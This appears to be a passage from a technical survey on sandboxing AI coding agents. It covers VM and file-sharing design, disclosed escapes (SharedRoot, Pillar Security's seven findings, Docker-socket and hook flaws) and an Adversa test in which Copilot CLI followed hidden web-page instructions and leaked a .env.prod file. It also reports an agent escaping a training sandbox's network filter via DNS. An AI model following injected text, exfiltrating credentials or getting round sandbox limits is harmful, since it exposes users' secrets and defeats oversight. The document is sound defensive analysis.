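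Cowork is no longer a separate product. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was combining Cowork with its ordinary chat product.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor running programs and file activity for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolated Claude also blocked the software's access, so all the activity inside looked like a single program.

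Anthropic responded by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* found that Cowork's activity didn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs, compliance interface or data exports, even for Enterprise customers. The one remaining channel left out prompts and tool names by default, so a company couldn't show an auditor what Claude had done on a machine.

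A virtual machine that security software can't inspect could also be useful to an intruder. In July 2026, the security company Armadin described two weaknesses in Cowork for Windows that together let someone gain full control inside the virtual machine and remove the network limits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic had told Armadin in March that this was not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

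That objection is reasonable with respect to containment, because an intruder who can run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without using Cowork. But SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) connects the findings to the visibility problem. An intruder might move into the virtual machine to do things that security software would notice on the host.

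### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box addresses part of this problem by recording everything that crosses the boundary. Each job runs in its own Firecracker microVM, which has no network card and can communicate with the host only through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. A control program on the host serves three ports on that channel. One carries commands in and file changes out, another carries web requests to a proxy on the host, and the third supplies the startup settings once and then closes.

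The control program submits each command that the host starts in the microVM, each outgoing connection and each file change to a separate program, the signer, which allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The agent can't reach the signer, which also signs a record of each decision. If the agent tries to contact an address outside the allowlist, a person on the host has up to two minutes to approve the connection. If the signer stops responding, the control program blocks all further commands and connections. Real credentials stay on the host. After the job, anyone can check offline whether the record has been altered.

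A sandbox with no network card closes routes that a network filter might miss. More capable models are better at finding such gaps. Ghosh notes that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because the filter didn't cover it. Code in a Tracekit Box can't make DNS requests, since the host does the lookups.

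Ghosh put the recording on the host because an agent with full control of the microVM could stop a monitor inside it or feed it false data. As a result, the record doesn't cover what happens inside the microVM. A script that runs a hundred commands produces one entry, plus entries for any connections or file changes it makes. On most encrypted connections, the proxy can identify which site the agent contacts but can't read what it sends. In the dependency upgrade, the record would show the same permitted connection to the package registry whether the agent was fetching the new library or leaking customers' names.

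This first release has some important gaps. It needs a Linux host and doesn't yet use Firecracker's jailer, which would confine an agent that had broken out of the microVM into the Firecracker program. In all the published runs, the signer ran under the same user account as the control program. The agent couldn't forge a record, but another program running under that account could have.

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, but each is a scripted test of one typical case, such as a request to a forbidden address. Ghosh has not tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape, or measured how much it slows work down. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, revealed nine flaws, and Ghosh fixed them all. Six were in the network proxy. The most serious could have sent a real credential to one site while recording a different site.

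### SharedRoot: an escape through a shared folder

On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how the researchers used a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control of Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac. They could then reach SSH keys and cloud credentials on the host, because the virtual machine had read and write access to the host's entire file system. They estimated that about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on macOS were exposed.

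The kernel flaw gave the researchers control of the virtual machine only. They reached the host's files through the shared file system, and this account doesn't involve a flaw in the hypervisor. If the host had shared only the user's chosen folder, the same attack would have exposed only that folder.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that the selected folder and Claude's settings folder were the only parts of the host visible to the virtual machine. SharedRoot suggests that this limit was enforced inside the virtual machine, where an attacker who controlled its kernel could remove it. Anthropic's article also said that only two of the virtual machine's six main protections were enforced outside its kernel and would survive such a takeover.

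The security company SOCRadar says Anthropic classified the SharedRoot report as "Informative". SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by real attackers and notes that the attack needed several conditions at once, including a vulnerable kernel and Cowork's local mode. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Anthropic's mitigation as partial. The kernel flaw had a fix by mid-June and Cowork had moved to running in the cloud by default, but people who still used it locally had to tighten their own settings.

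Running the agent in the cloud removes this route to the Mac, but doesn't necessarily keep the agent away from local files. PIAIC's *Cowork crash course*, a third-party guide, describes a "desktop bridge" that lets a cloud session use a connected local folder while the Claude desktop app is open. The agent can then do from the cloud whatever it is allowed to do in that folder.

### Where a stronger wall helps

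The published flaws in Docker Sandboxes follow a similar pattern. The stack.watch page *Docker Sandboxes*, which collects published vulnerability records, lists 12 vulnerabilities for 2026, none described as a flaw in the hypervisor itself. Five involve shared or copied files, three involve ports or network limits, two involve credentials, and one involves a relay to programs on the host. The remaining one requires an attacker who already has an account on the host.

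The most severe vulnerability, rated 9.4 out of 10, was in the program that serves shared folders to the microVM on macOS. It could let hostile code read and change files anywhere that program had access. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) records another, in which a folder the user had shared as read-only remained writable.

Such a list may make hypervisors look better than they are, because flaws in another supplier's hypervisor might be listed under that supplier's name, and researchers may pay more attention to new code. But Anthropic reports the same experience with its own products, where the older components (the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp) held up and the network proxy it wrote itself failed. Skilled attackers have targeted those older components for years, whereas the code that moves files, requests and credentials across the boundary is often new.

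A microVM is still worth having. It protects the host from kernel flaws that operating-system rules and containers can't guard against, and it lets the agent install software or run Docker without administrator rights on the host. The protection matters most when the agent runs unfamiliar code and little else crosses the boundary, because breaking out is then the main way to do harm. An agent that already has the user's home folder and a powerful token can do a lot of harm without breaking out.

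In the dependency upgrade, a microVM would protect the developer's computer if the new library contained an attack on the kernel. It would also hide the SSH keys that Claude Code's sandbox leaves readable by default, although a stricter file rule could also do that. The risks from the spreadsheet, the package token and the project files would remain. Docker Sandboxes shares the project folder directly by default when a user starts an agent with its run command, and Docker states that with this kind of sharing there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files.

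## What is exposed when files are shared with the sandbox?

By default, Docker Sandboxes shares the project folder directly. The other ways to get files into a sandbox protect the user's originals better, but most do little to limit what the agent can read.

### Mounts, copies, clones and overlays

A mount makes a host folder visible inside the sandbox, so both sides work with the same files. A copy gives the agent its own files. The methods below are variations on these two.

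| Method | What the agent can read | What it can change or destroy on the host | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-write mount | Everything in the folder, including hidden files | Anything in the folder, immediately | Very little |
| Read-write mount that forbids deletion | Everything in the folder | The contents of any file | Help with clearing out old files |
| Read-only mount | Everything in the folder | Nothing | The agent has to save its work elsewhere |
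| Private clone beside a read-only mount | Everything in the project, including files that Git ignores | Nothing until the user merges the work | The user has to fetch and merge |
| Filtered copy with an overlay | Only what the sandbox copied in | Nothing until the user applies the changes | Some files the job needs may be missing |
| One-off transfer | Only what the user sent | Nothing, because the agent has a copy | One extra step for every file |

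A read-write mount is the most convenient because the agent's changes show up in the developer's editor immediately. But the agent can also delete work that the developer hasn't yet committed to Git, the system that records the project's history. Committed work may be lost too, because Git normally keeps the history in a .git folder inside the project, which the agent can also delete.

Even this kind of mount can fail to notify programs in the sandbox when a file changes on the host. In one of Prasakis's nine file-sharing tests, a program in the sandbox waited for such a notice, and none of the five products delivered it. Tools that rebuild an application whenever the developer saves a file often depend on these notices.

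Anthropic gave Cowork three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third guards against an agent deleting the files in the wrong folder, but the agent can still overwrite their contents. A read-only mount prevents both if the product enforces it properly. One of the published flaws in Docker Sandboxes was a failure to do so. With a read-only mount, the agent also needs somewhere else to save its work.

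In clone mode, Docker Sandboxes mounts the repository read-only, and the agent makes its changes in a private Git clone inside the microVM. The changes don't reach the developer's files until the developer fetches and merges them. Several agents can also work on one repository without overwriting each other's changes. Fetching and merging adds little work for developers, who already handle their colleagues' changes this way.

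However, Docker warns that clone mode protects the repository only from modification. The agent can still read everything through the mount, including files that Git ignores. Developers often tell Git to ignore a file because it contains passwords that they want to keep out of the project's history. Docker also writes that credentials in the repository's Git settings stay on the host. They don't enter the clone, but the agent can presumably still read them through the mount, which includes the .git folder where the settings are stored.

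An overlay puts an empty writable layer on top of files that the agent can't change. The agent sees one ordinary folder, but all its edits go into the writable layer, so the sandbox can later extract exactly what the agent changed. A one-off transfer is simpler and narrower, because the user sends in a single file and the agent's copy doesn't update when the original changes.

### Links that lead out of the folder

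An agent limited to one folder can still reach files outside it through a symbolic link, which is a small file that contains the path of another file. A program that opens the link gets the other file. Suppose a link in the project points to the user's SSH key. If the sandbox checks the path as written, the path is inside the project, so the sandbox allows the request. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key. Anthropic therefore recommends resolving the link first and checking the path it leads to.

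An attacker can supply such a link, as Orca Security demonstrated against Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, in a Codespace (GitHub's cloud development environment). A crafted pull request contained a link to an internal file, and when Copilot read that file, it exposed a GitHub access token. According to Security Arsenal, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw.

Docker Sandboxes doesn't follow symbolic links that lead outside the shared folder, but hard links are more difficult to detect. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target path to resolve, so the file's other name can't be found by checking its path in the project. Docker warns that if a file in a directly mounted workspace is a hard link to a file outside it, the agent can read and modify the outside file. Clone mode prevents the agent from modifying that file but not from reading it.

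A symbolic link within the shared folder worked in all five products in Prasakis's comparison, but the test did not include a link pointing outside the folder.

### Reading outside the workspace

Some agents can read other folders without a link. Claude Code's sandbox, like Cursor's, allows reading outside the workspace by default. The only exceptions are certain denied directories, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. Codex has a similar default, which OpenAI describes as limiting where the agent can edit files but not where it can read them.

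Compilers and test tools load libraries and settings from many parts of the computer, so strictly limiting which files they can read would break some of them. The microVM products avoid this problem by giving the agent a separate system with its own tools. In Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and Tracekit Box, the agent can read only the host files that the user or the product has brought in.

Users of Claude Code and Codex can restrict which files the agent reads, but the settings are easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, sandbox rules cover shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files. The University of Vermont points out in its guide that a sandbox rule denying access to a folder doesn't apply to the built-in tool. But Claude Code applies the paths in permission rules to sandboxed commands as well, so it is safer to protect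 a file with a permission rule.

Claude Code combines the sandbox rules from company, user and project settings, and a rule that allows reading a path overrides one that denies it. A user can therefore restore read access to a folder that the company blocked, unless an administrator has also locked the list of allowed paths.

Since version 0.125, Codex has been able to block all reading of chosen files. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how to use this to protect password files, SSH keys and cloud credentials. The option is part of a newer system of permission profiles, and OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex normally ignores the user's default profile if any settings file it loads contains the older sandbox setting. Course slides from UT Austin give students a settings file that contains the older setting. If a student added a profile to protect a password file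 but left that setting in place, the profile would not protect the file.

### What a project folder contains

Even an agent that can read only the project folder may find much of what an attacker would want. Many projects keep passwords and keys in a file named .env, which the application reads when it starts. A separate file named .env.prod usually holds those for the live service.

Coding agents can leave more secrets in the folder. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, including any password in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public repositories. The exceptions that users create when they tire of prompts can therefore leak secrets as well as weaken the checks.

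Projects may also contain customer data, for example in test files, database copies or screenshots attached to bug reports. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) describes images from more than 300 organizations that ended up in public repositories during AI-assisted code reviews. These cases came to light because the images became public, but an agent working in a private folder can read the same kinds of material without anyone noticing.

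Git history can expose secrets that are no longer in the current files. If a developer commits a password and deletes it the next day, the password stays in the earlier version, and an ordinary clone copies the full history.

The folder also contains text that strangers wrote, such as documentation, comments in borrowed code and the contents of installed packages. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports on a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security program, in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put the user's credentials at risk. With such a repository, an agent limited to the project folder can still have access to both the attacker's instructions and the secrets the attacker wants.

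### Adversa's test of Copilot CLI

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a secret in a project file leaked during an October 2026 test by the AI security company Adversa. Adversa had Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's agent, read a single web page in autopilot mode, in which the agent carries out steps without stopping to ask. The page contained scrambled instructions that safety filters couldn't read, but the agent unscrambled and followed them. The contents of a .env.prod file reached an outside server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

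One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot's automatic setting chooses the model without showing the user which one, so a request that is safe in one session could leak a password in the next.

GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Similarly, under GitHub's general bug bounty rules, a report on prompt injection may qualify for a reward if, for instance, the agent acts without a confirmation that the product requires. In autopilot mode, however, the user has already given up those confirmations.

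GitHub's reasoning is fair about autopilot, because the user switched it on, but less convincing about the web page. Developers routinely look things up online, and they can't be expected to spot instructions that even the safety filters couldn't read.

If the file was in its usual place in the project, the agent could still have read it from a sandbox that shared only the project folder. Protecting it would have required limiting the network or keeping the file away from the agent. GitHub offers something close to the second option, but only to Business and Enterprise customers. In *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), GitHub announced in September that Copilot CLI no longer uses files that an administrator has excluded.

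Later in October, GitHub also made assisted permissions generally available. With this feature, a model approves requests to run a command, access a file path or open a web address if they are clearly safe, and leaves the rest to the user (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands*). This is safer than autopilot, but it has the same weakness as other model-based approval. Opening a web page and reading a project file both look harmless when the model judges them separately.

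### SideKernel and Tracekit Box

SideKernel and Tracekit Box treat the project folder in opposite ways. SideKernel mounts the current folder automatically. Prasakis concedes that this looks contrary to standard security practice, but argues that it matches what users expect, because Claude Code also works in the current folder when it runs on the host. Prasakis accepts the risk to everything in that folder, which could hold much more than one project. If the user started SideKernel from the home folder by mistake, it would share the SSH keys and personal documents there.

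Any other file needs the user's approval on the Mac. SideKernel gives Claude instructions for requesting files, so the user can ask for a file or drag it into the session. This is quicker than typing a copy command, as users do in Docker Sandboxes. But Claude can also request a whole folder, so a user who approves without reading the request may share far more than intended.

This arrangement prompts the user about files the agent seldom needs, but never about the folder where it does most of its work. Prompting for every project file would be too disruptive. However, the .env file is left unprotected, and because SideKernel has no allowlist, the agent can read that file while the network is fully open for package downloads.

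People often copy passwords, so a shared clipboard can expose a secret that isn't in any shared file. SideKernel's clipboard carries text in both directions and images into the sandbox, and Prasakis lists no accepted risk for it. Docker is more cautious and lets programs in its local sandboxes write text to the host's clipboard but not read text already there. They can read images only if the user turns that on. Docker also advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting on the host.

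Ghosh's Tracekit Box copies the developer's checkout (their working copy of the repository) onto a read-only disk and adds an overlay for the agent's changes. It never mounts the developer's folder. The copy leaves out the .git folder and everything Git ignores. It also leaves out files that usually hold credentials, even if Git doesn't ignore them. These include .env files, private keys and .npmrc, a settings file for JavaScript packages that can contain an access token. In one of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, the sandbox contained a test project's ordinary tracked files but not its .env file or .git folder.

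Tracekit Box also searches the project for the values of credentials the user has registered with it, and refuses files that contain them. Because these two filters catch only familiar file names and registered values, an unregistered password in an ordinary settings file would still get through, and so would customer data.

The missing files make some work harder. Without the Git history, the agent can't look up when a bug first appeared or why a colleague changed a line. Developers usually tell Git to ignore installed packages, so the agent has to download them again. Tests that need the .env file fail until the user supplies its values in another way.

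The user also has to wait until the sandbox has stopped to get the agent's changes, which come back as a patch, a file that lists the edits. Tracekit Box decides on every file in the patch before writing any to the checkout. If the writing then fails partway, it names the files it has already changed but doesn't restore them. Changes the agent made outside its workspace are lost when the sandbox stops.

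### The repository and the spreadsheet

For the dependency upgrade, a private clone of the repository works well. The work will end up in a pull request anyway, so fetching it from a clone adds little effort, and if the agent deletes the wrong files, the developer's own copies survive. But in Docker's clone mode, the agent could still read a .env file or a package token in the project folder, so the developer should move them out of the folder first. Tracekit Box would automatically leave out a token stored in .npmrc, but the private packages would then fail to install until the developer provided access another way.

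The customer's spreadsheet is in Downloads, outside the project. By default, an agent in Claude Code's sandbox or Codex could already read everything in Downloads, so the developer wouldn't have to share the file. In SideKernel, the agent would ask for the file, and the developer should check that the request names the spreadsheet and not the whole folder. In Docker Sandboxes, the developer would copy it in from the host.

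Tracekit Box takes its files from the checkout, so the developer would probably put the spreadsheet there, under a name that Git doesn't ignore. The developer could then commit the spreadsheet by accident, and the pull request would include the customers' names.

Giving the sandbox a copy of a spreadsheet protects the original from damage but still exposes the customers' names. Replacing them with invented names would prevent this, as long as the altered file still causes the problem the developer wants to test.

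## How can files written inside the sandbox run code outside it?

Giving the agent a copy or clone protects the developer's originals, but the agent's versions of the files eventually have to leave the sandbox. Editors, Git and build servers read some of the files in a project folder to decide which programs to run. If the agent changes one of those files, a program outside the sandbox may later run an attacker's code with that program's wider access. The agent can cause this without writing anything outside its workspace.

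### Programs that act on project files

In the simplest case, which involves no security flaw, an agent edits a test inside a sandbox. The developer then runs the tests in an ordinary terminal, where the edited code has the developer's full access to the computer.

Many programs also act on project files without the developer asking them to. When someone opens a folder in a code editor, a Python extension may start the copy of Python it finds there. The editor's Git integration scans the repository, which can make Git run helper programs named in its settings. Other files define tasks for the editor, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as when an agent finishes its turn. When new code arrives, a build server runs commands it finds in the repository.

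*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) distinguishes between what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox do with the files it wrote. Many sandboxes control only the first two. For years, developers have let programs act on settings automatically, assuming that people wrote the settings and colleagues reviewed them. But an agent may write them because of a stranger's text in a README.

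An agent can write a file that an unconfined program uses later, perhaps after the agent's session has ended. Lampson's rule that a confined program must not call an unconfined one doesn't quite cover this problem, because the agent never calls the other program. A microVM that shares the project folder directly doesn't prevent it.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security. On July 20, 2026, the company began publishing seven findings about Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents.

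| Product | How the boundary failed | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox rules allowed anything they didn't list as forbidden | Google rated it hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Google rated it hard to exploit |
| Cursor | The editor ran hooks from a settings file in the workspace | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The path rules missed a Git folder with an unusual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
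| Cursor | An extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had replaced | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands went by the command's name | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity flaw |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | The agent could send requests to Docker's background service | Three different answers |

Pillar sells a product that records which files an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them, and whether code then ran. It therefore benefits if companies conclude that a sandbox isn't enough. In November 2026, Pillar announced that Vanta would acquire it. But Cursor and OpenAI changed their products in response to the flaws Pillar reported, so the evidence for those flaws doesn't come only from Pillar.

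Cymulate, another security vendor, had also found recurring weaknesses in five coding tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*). According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, Cymulate had already described settings files that an agent creates inside a sandbox and that later run outside it. Pillar's commercial interest matters more for its advice to monitor these handoffs, which its product does. Most of its other advice requires no such product.

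### Denylists and settings that contain commands

Pillar sorts the findings into four kinds of failure. In the first, the sandbox relies on a denylist, which allows every operation it doesn't specifically block. Antigravity's Seatbelt rules on macOS worked this way, and they left open some of the many ways to start a program. Agents are good at finding such gaps because they can read the error from a failed attempt and try something else.

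The fix is to block everything by default and allow only what the agent needs, as Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI do on macOS. But any tool that needs something unlisted then stops working, and failures like this lead developers to turn the sandbox off.

In the second kind of failure, a settings file contains commands that the product runs. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124* describes how Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in the workspace without asking the user specifically about them. An agent could create that file, and the hooks would then run with the user's access whenever a turn ended. The file was in Claude Code's format, which Cursor also reads. A vendor therefore has to protect every settings format its product loads, including those that other companies designed.

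Many Python projects have a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of Python and its packages. *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), a record in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a sandboxed agent in Cursor could replace the Python program in that folder, without changing a settings file. Microsoft's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, would then start the replacement.

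Cursor has had more than one flaw involving Git. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-26268 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) describes an earlier one, fixed in version 2.5, that let an agent write to Git's settings and hooks, which Git would run the next time something triggered them. But a Git folder can have a name other than .git, and a folder with a different name still got past Cursor's rules until version 3.0.0. That version came out on April 2, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026), so users had more than three months to update before Pillar published.

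Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality, but lowered their severity. It reasoned that an attack would work only if the developer was deceived or trusted a repository containing injected instructions. Pillar replied that developers encounter such repositories in their everyday work. Google had not patched either flaw when The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* appeared in July.

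Google's argument about likelihood is reasonable, because the model also has to follow the attacker's text, and recent models rarely do. But a sandbox is meant for the times when the model does follow it, so the need for a successful injection is a weak reason to leave a sandbox flaw unfixed. Other vendors judged similar flaws more severely. The official records rate Cursor's Python and Docker flaws at 7.7 out of 10, a score that already accounts for the special conditions an attack requires.

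### Commands trusted by name

Many agents have a list of commands they can run without asking. Codex's list included "git show", which normally displays an earlier change to the code. But some Git options write files or start other programs. Codex approved the command by name without accounting for what its options could do, so a command that looked read-only could run an attacker's code.

A developer who reads every command can also miss this problem. A Docker blog post describes another flaw in Cursor, which Pillar disclosed in January 2026. The agent could silently change environment variables, the settings that a program inherits when it starts. If the developer later approved an ordinary command, such as one that lists the project's branches, that command could run the attacker's code instead. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3.

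Pillar recommends judging the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in, the settings it loads and its possible side effects. Ghosh does some of this in Tracekit Box for commands that the host starts in the microVM. The signer, a separate program that allows or blocks each crossing, receives any environment variables set for that command as part of the command line. Tracekit Box rejects most variables that would change which code a program loads.

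This takes detailed knowledge of every tool on the list, and the tools keep changing. Letting approved commands run without a prompt but inside the sandbox is more reliable, because a mistake in the list can do less damage there.

### Local services outside the sandbox

Docker Desktop runs a background service that starts containers when other programs request them through a socket, a local connection point. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), an article by the developer of a sandbox, explains that access to this socket amounts to administrator access to the host, because the service accepts requests from anyone who can reach it and can share any host folder with a container.

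Pillar found that on macOS, sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could use Docker to read and change files throughout the user's home folder. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), a Cursor agent could also run commands on the host without another permission prompt. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, explains that the sandbox rules restrict only the requests that the agent's own processes make to the kernel. The Docker service is a separate program with its own access, so those rules don't apply to work it does on the agent's behalf.

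The three vendors received nearly identical reports. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid Lisichkin, but classified the report as informational because the problem depends on the user's settings. OpenAI also said that in its current permission system, Codex can't use such sockets unless the active profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already explained the risk.

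Techzine reported that the issue had been fixed in all three products, and Pillar's summary marks it as fixed, but Lisichkin's longer account describes a fix only for Cursor. Lisichkin tested Codex with an older style of sandbox setting and with network access turned on, so OpenAI's answer may not reassure people who still use that setting.

The safest default is to give the agent no access to the host's Docker service. AkitaOnRails changed AI-Jail so that users have to turn Docker access on, and see a warning when they do. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude Code's sandbox. Its workaround for people who need Docker is to run those commands outside the sandbox, but then only the permission check protects the host. Docker Sandboxes has a better solution, which is to run a private Docker service inside each microVM.

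Docker is the best-known example, but databases, build services and cloud command-line tools on a developer's machine may also accept requests from local programs and carry them out with more access than the agent has.

### Settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

Someone else's repository can also contain a dangerous settings file before the agent has done anything. When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had answered.

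The simplest of these attacks begins when a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, so the hook ran before the prompt to trust the project appeared. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records a flaw of this kind in versions before 1.0.111.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another case, involving Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. When Claude Code checked Yarn's version number, Yarn first loaded plugins from the untrusted project. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), the flaw affected people with Yarn 3.0 or later, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 1.0.39. The model made no decision in either case, so its resistance to prompt injection could not have helped.

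Each time, Anthropic fixed this by not reading the project's settings until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

The protection then depends on whether the user understands the prompt. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* found that the prompt referred to running files "with your permission", which suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. It did ask before running ordinary shell commands, but once the user had accepted the general prompt, it ran a project hook immediately without asking again. A developer might well trust a project enough to read its code but not enough to run every command in its settings.

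Trusting a folder once also doesn't guarantee that its later contents will be safe, because an agent can add new settings during any session. It can also leave plain text that affects later sessions. Claude Code starts each session by loading a file named CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for the agent, and Anthropic warns that text injected into such a file is loaded again every time. Removing that text matters as much as removing a malicious hook, though it looks like ordinary documentation.

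### Write-protected files and confined helpers

One defense is to make the dangerous files read-only inside an otherwise writable workspace. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex does this with the .git folder. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (2026), a third-party guide, adds that Codex protects its own settings folder and follows the pointer files that Git uses when a project's Git folder is somewhere else. These protections apply even if the user's rules would allow the agent to write there. A sample permission profile from OpenAI also protects .devcontainer, a folder that editors use to set up a development environment.

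In Claude Code, a permission rule is the safer way to protect a file from being read or edited. Anthropic also warns against allowing writes to folders outside the project that contain installed programs or the settings that load when a terminal starts, because other programs and users may later run what the agent puts there.

Write protection makes some work harder. Git stores new commits in the .git folder, so an agent that can't write there can't commit its work unless the sandbox allows an exception. Some tasks also legitimately require changing a build file or an editor setting. The sandbox can then prompt the user to approve changes to that one file. These prompts should be rare enough that the user considers each one carefully.

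But nobody can list every dangerous file, as the second Git flaw in Cursor showed. The agent also needs to write to some files that other programs run. To upgrade a Python library, for example, it has to change the project's virtual environment, the folder that held the replaced copy of Python.

Pillar therefore recommends running helper programs under the agent's limits wherever possible. If the Python extension and the Git integration also run inside the sandbox, a malicious setting gives the attacker little access that the agent didn't already have. This solves the problem more fully than any list of names, but it moves part of the developer's editor into the sandbox. The sandbox would then have to let in any of the developer's logins, or files from elsewhere on the host, that the extensions need.

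### Tracking what the agent wrote

Programs on the host could treat files differently depending on who wrote them. Pillar recommends recording which files came from the user, from the repository and from the agent. An editor could then ask before running a task the agent wrote, but run the user's own tasks as usual. The record has to stay attached to a file when someone copies or renames it, and it has to cover generated files. If the agent writes a script and the script writes a hook, the hook should count as the agent's work.

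*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them. It also saves earlier states, so the agent can notice and undo its own mistakes. The agent corrected itself in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in all 11 YoloFS held back every change for the user to review. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to step in less often.

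These results are encouraging for accidents, but 11 tasks is a small sample, and an agent following an attacker's text may not correct itself. Holding the changes back still helps in that case, because no program should act on them while they are held, but the user then has to recognize any dangerous change.

### Tracekit Box's patch process

A sandbox can also return the agent's work as a patch, so that programs on the host never see the files while the agent is working. In Tracekit Box, Ghosh treats this patch as hostile because an agent that controls the microVM could tamper with it. The patch must pass several checks before it can change the developer's files.

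1. When the sandbox stops, the host saves a patch containing the agent's changes to the workspace.
2. The host reads the patch with a strict parser. It then has Git read the same patch in an empty folder, and refuses the patch if the two readings differ.
3. The host builds the changed files in a temporary folder. It runs Git there without the user's settings, so that none of the user's hooks or other helper programs act on the agent's patch.
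4. If the patch changes a file on a list of sensitive files, the process stops unless the user has explicitly allowed such changes.
5. The signer allows or refuses each file. A single refusal stops the entire patch.
6. The host checks that the developer's files haven't changed in the meantime, and then writes the new versions itself. It never writes through a symbolic link to another folder.

The comparison in step 2 prevents the signer from approving one change while Git makes another. Ghosh's fuzzing found such a mismatch in a patch line that Tracekit Box interpreted as marking a new or deleted file but Git interpreted as an ordinary file name. Tracekit Box now refuses such patches.

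The care in step 6 is also justified. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in the commands that copy files out of Docker containers and Docker Sandboxes. A malicious sandbox could make the copy command create or overwrite files outside the folder the user had chosen, including settings that run code on the host. A user who copied files out because it seemed safer could have lost control of the computer.

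The sensitive files in step 4 fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Why a change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Build and automation | GitHub and GitLab build files, hooks that run before a commit | They set commands that run on build servers or the developer's machine |
| Git behavior | .gitignore, .gitattributes, .gitmodules | They affect which files Git includes and how it handles them |
| The next run | Tracekit Box's own settings, .devcontainer, VS Code tasks, some package tool settings | They could weaken the next sandbox or run commands outside it |
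| Credentials | .npmrc, .netrc, private keys | They can hold tokens and determine which account a tool uses |

Ghosh's list covers the kind of task file that Pillar used against Antigravity. But it omits the Claude Code settings file behind one of Cursor's flaws, so it has gaps too. It also has to leave out source code, tests and lists of dependencies, because agents change them in almost every job.

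For each file, the signer receives the path, a fingerprint of the contents, and details such as whether the change deletes the file, but not the contents themselves. It can therefore enforce a rule that no agent may change a build file, but it can't detect that an ordinary source file now leaks passwords. A person has to check the patch for that.

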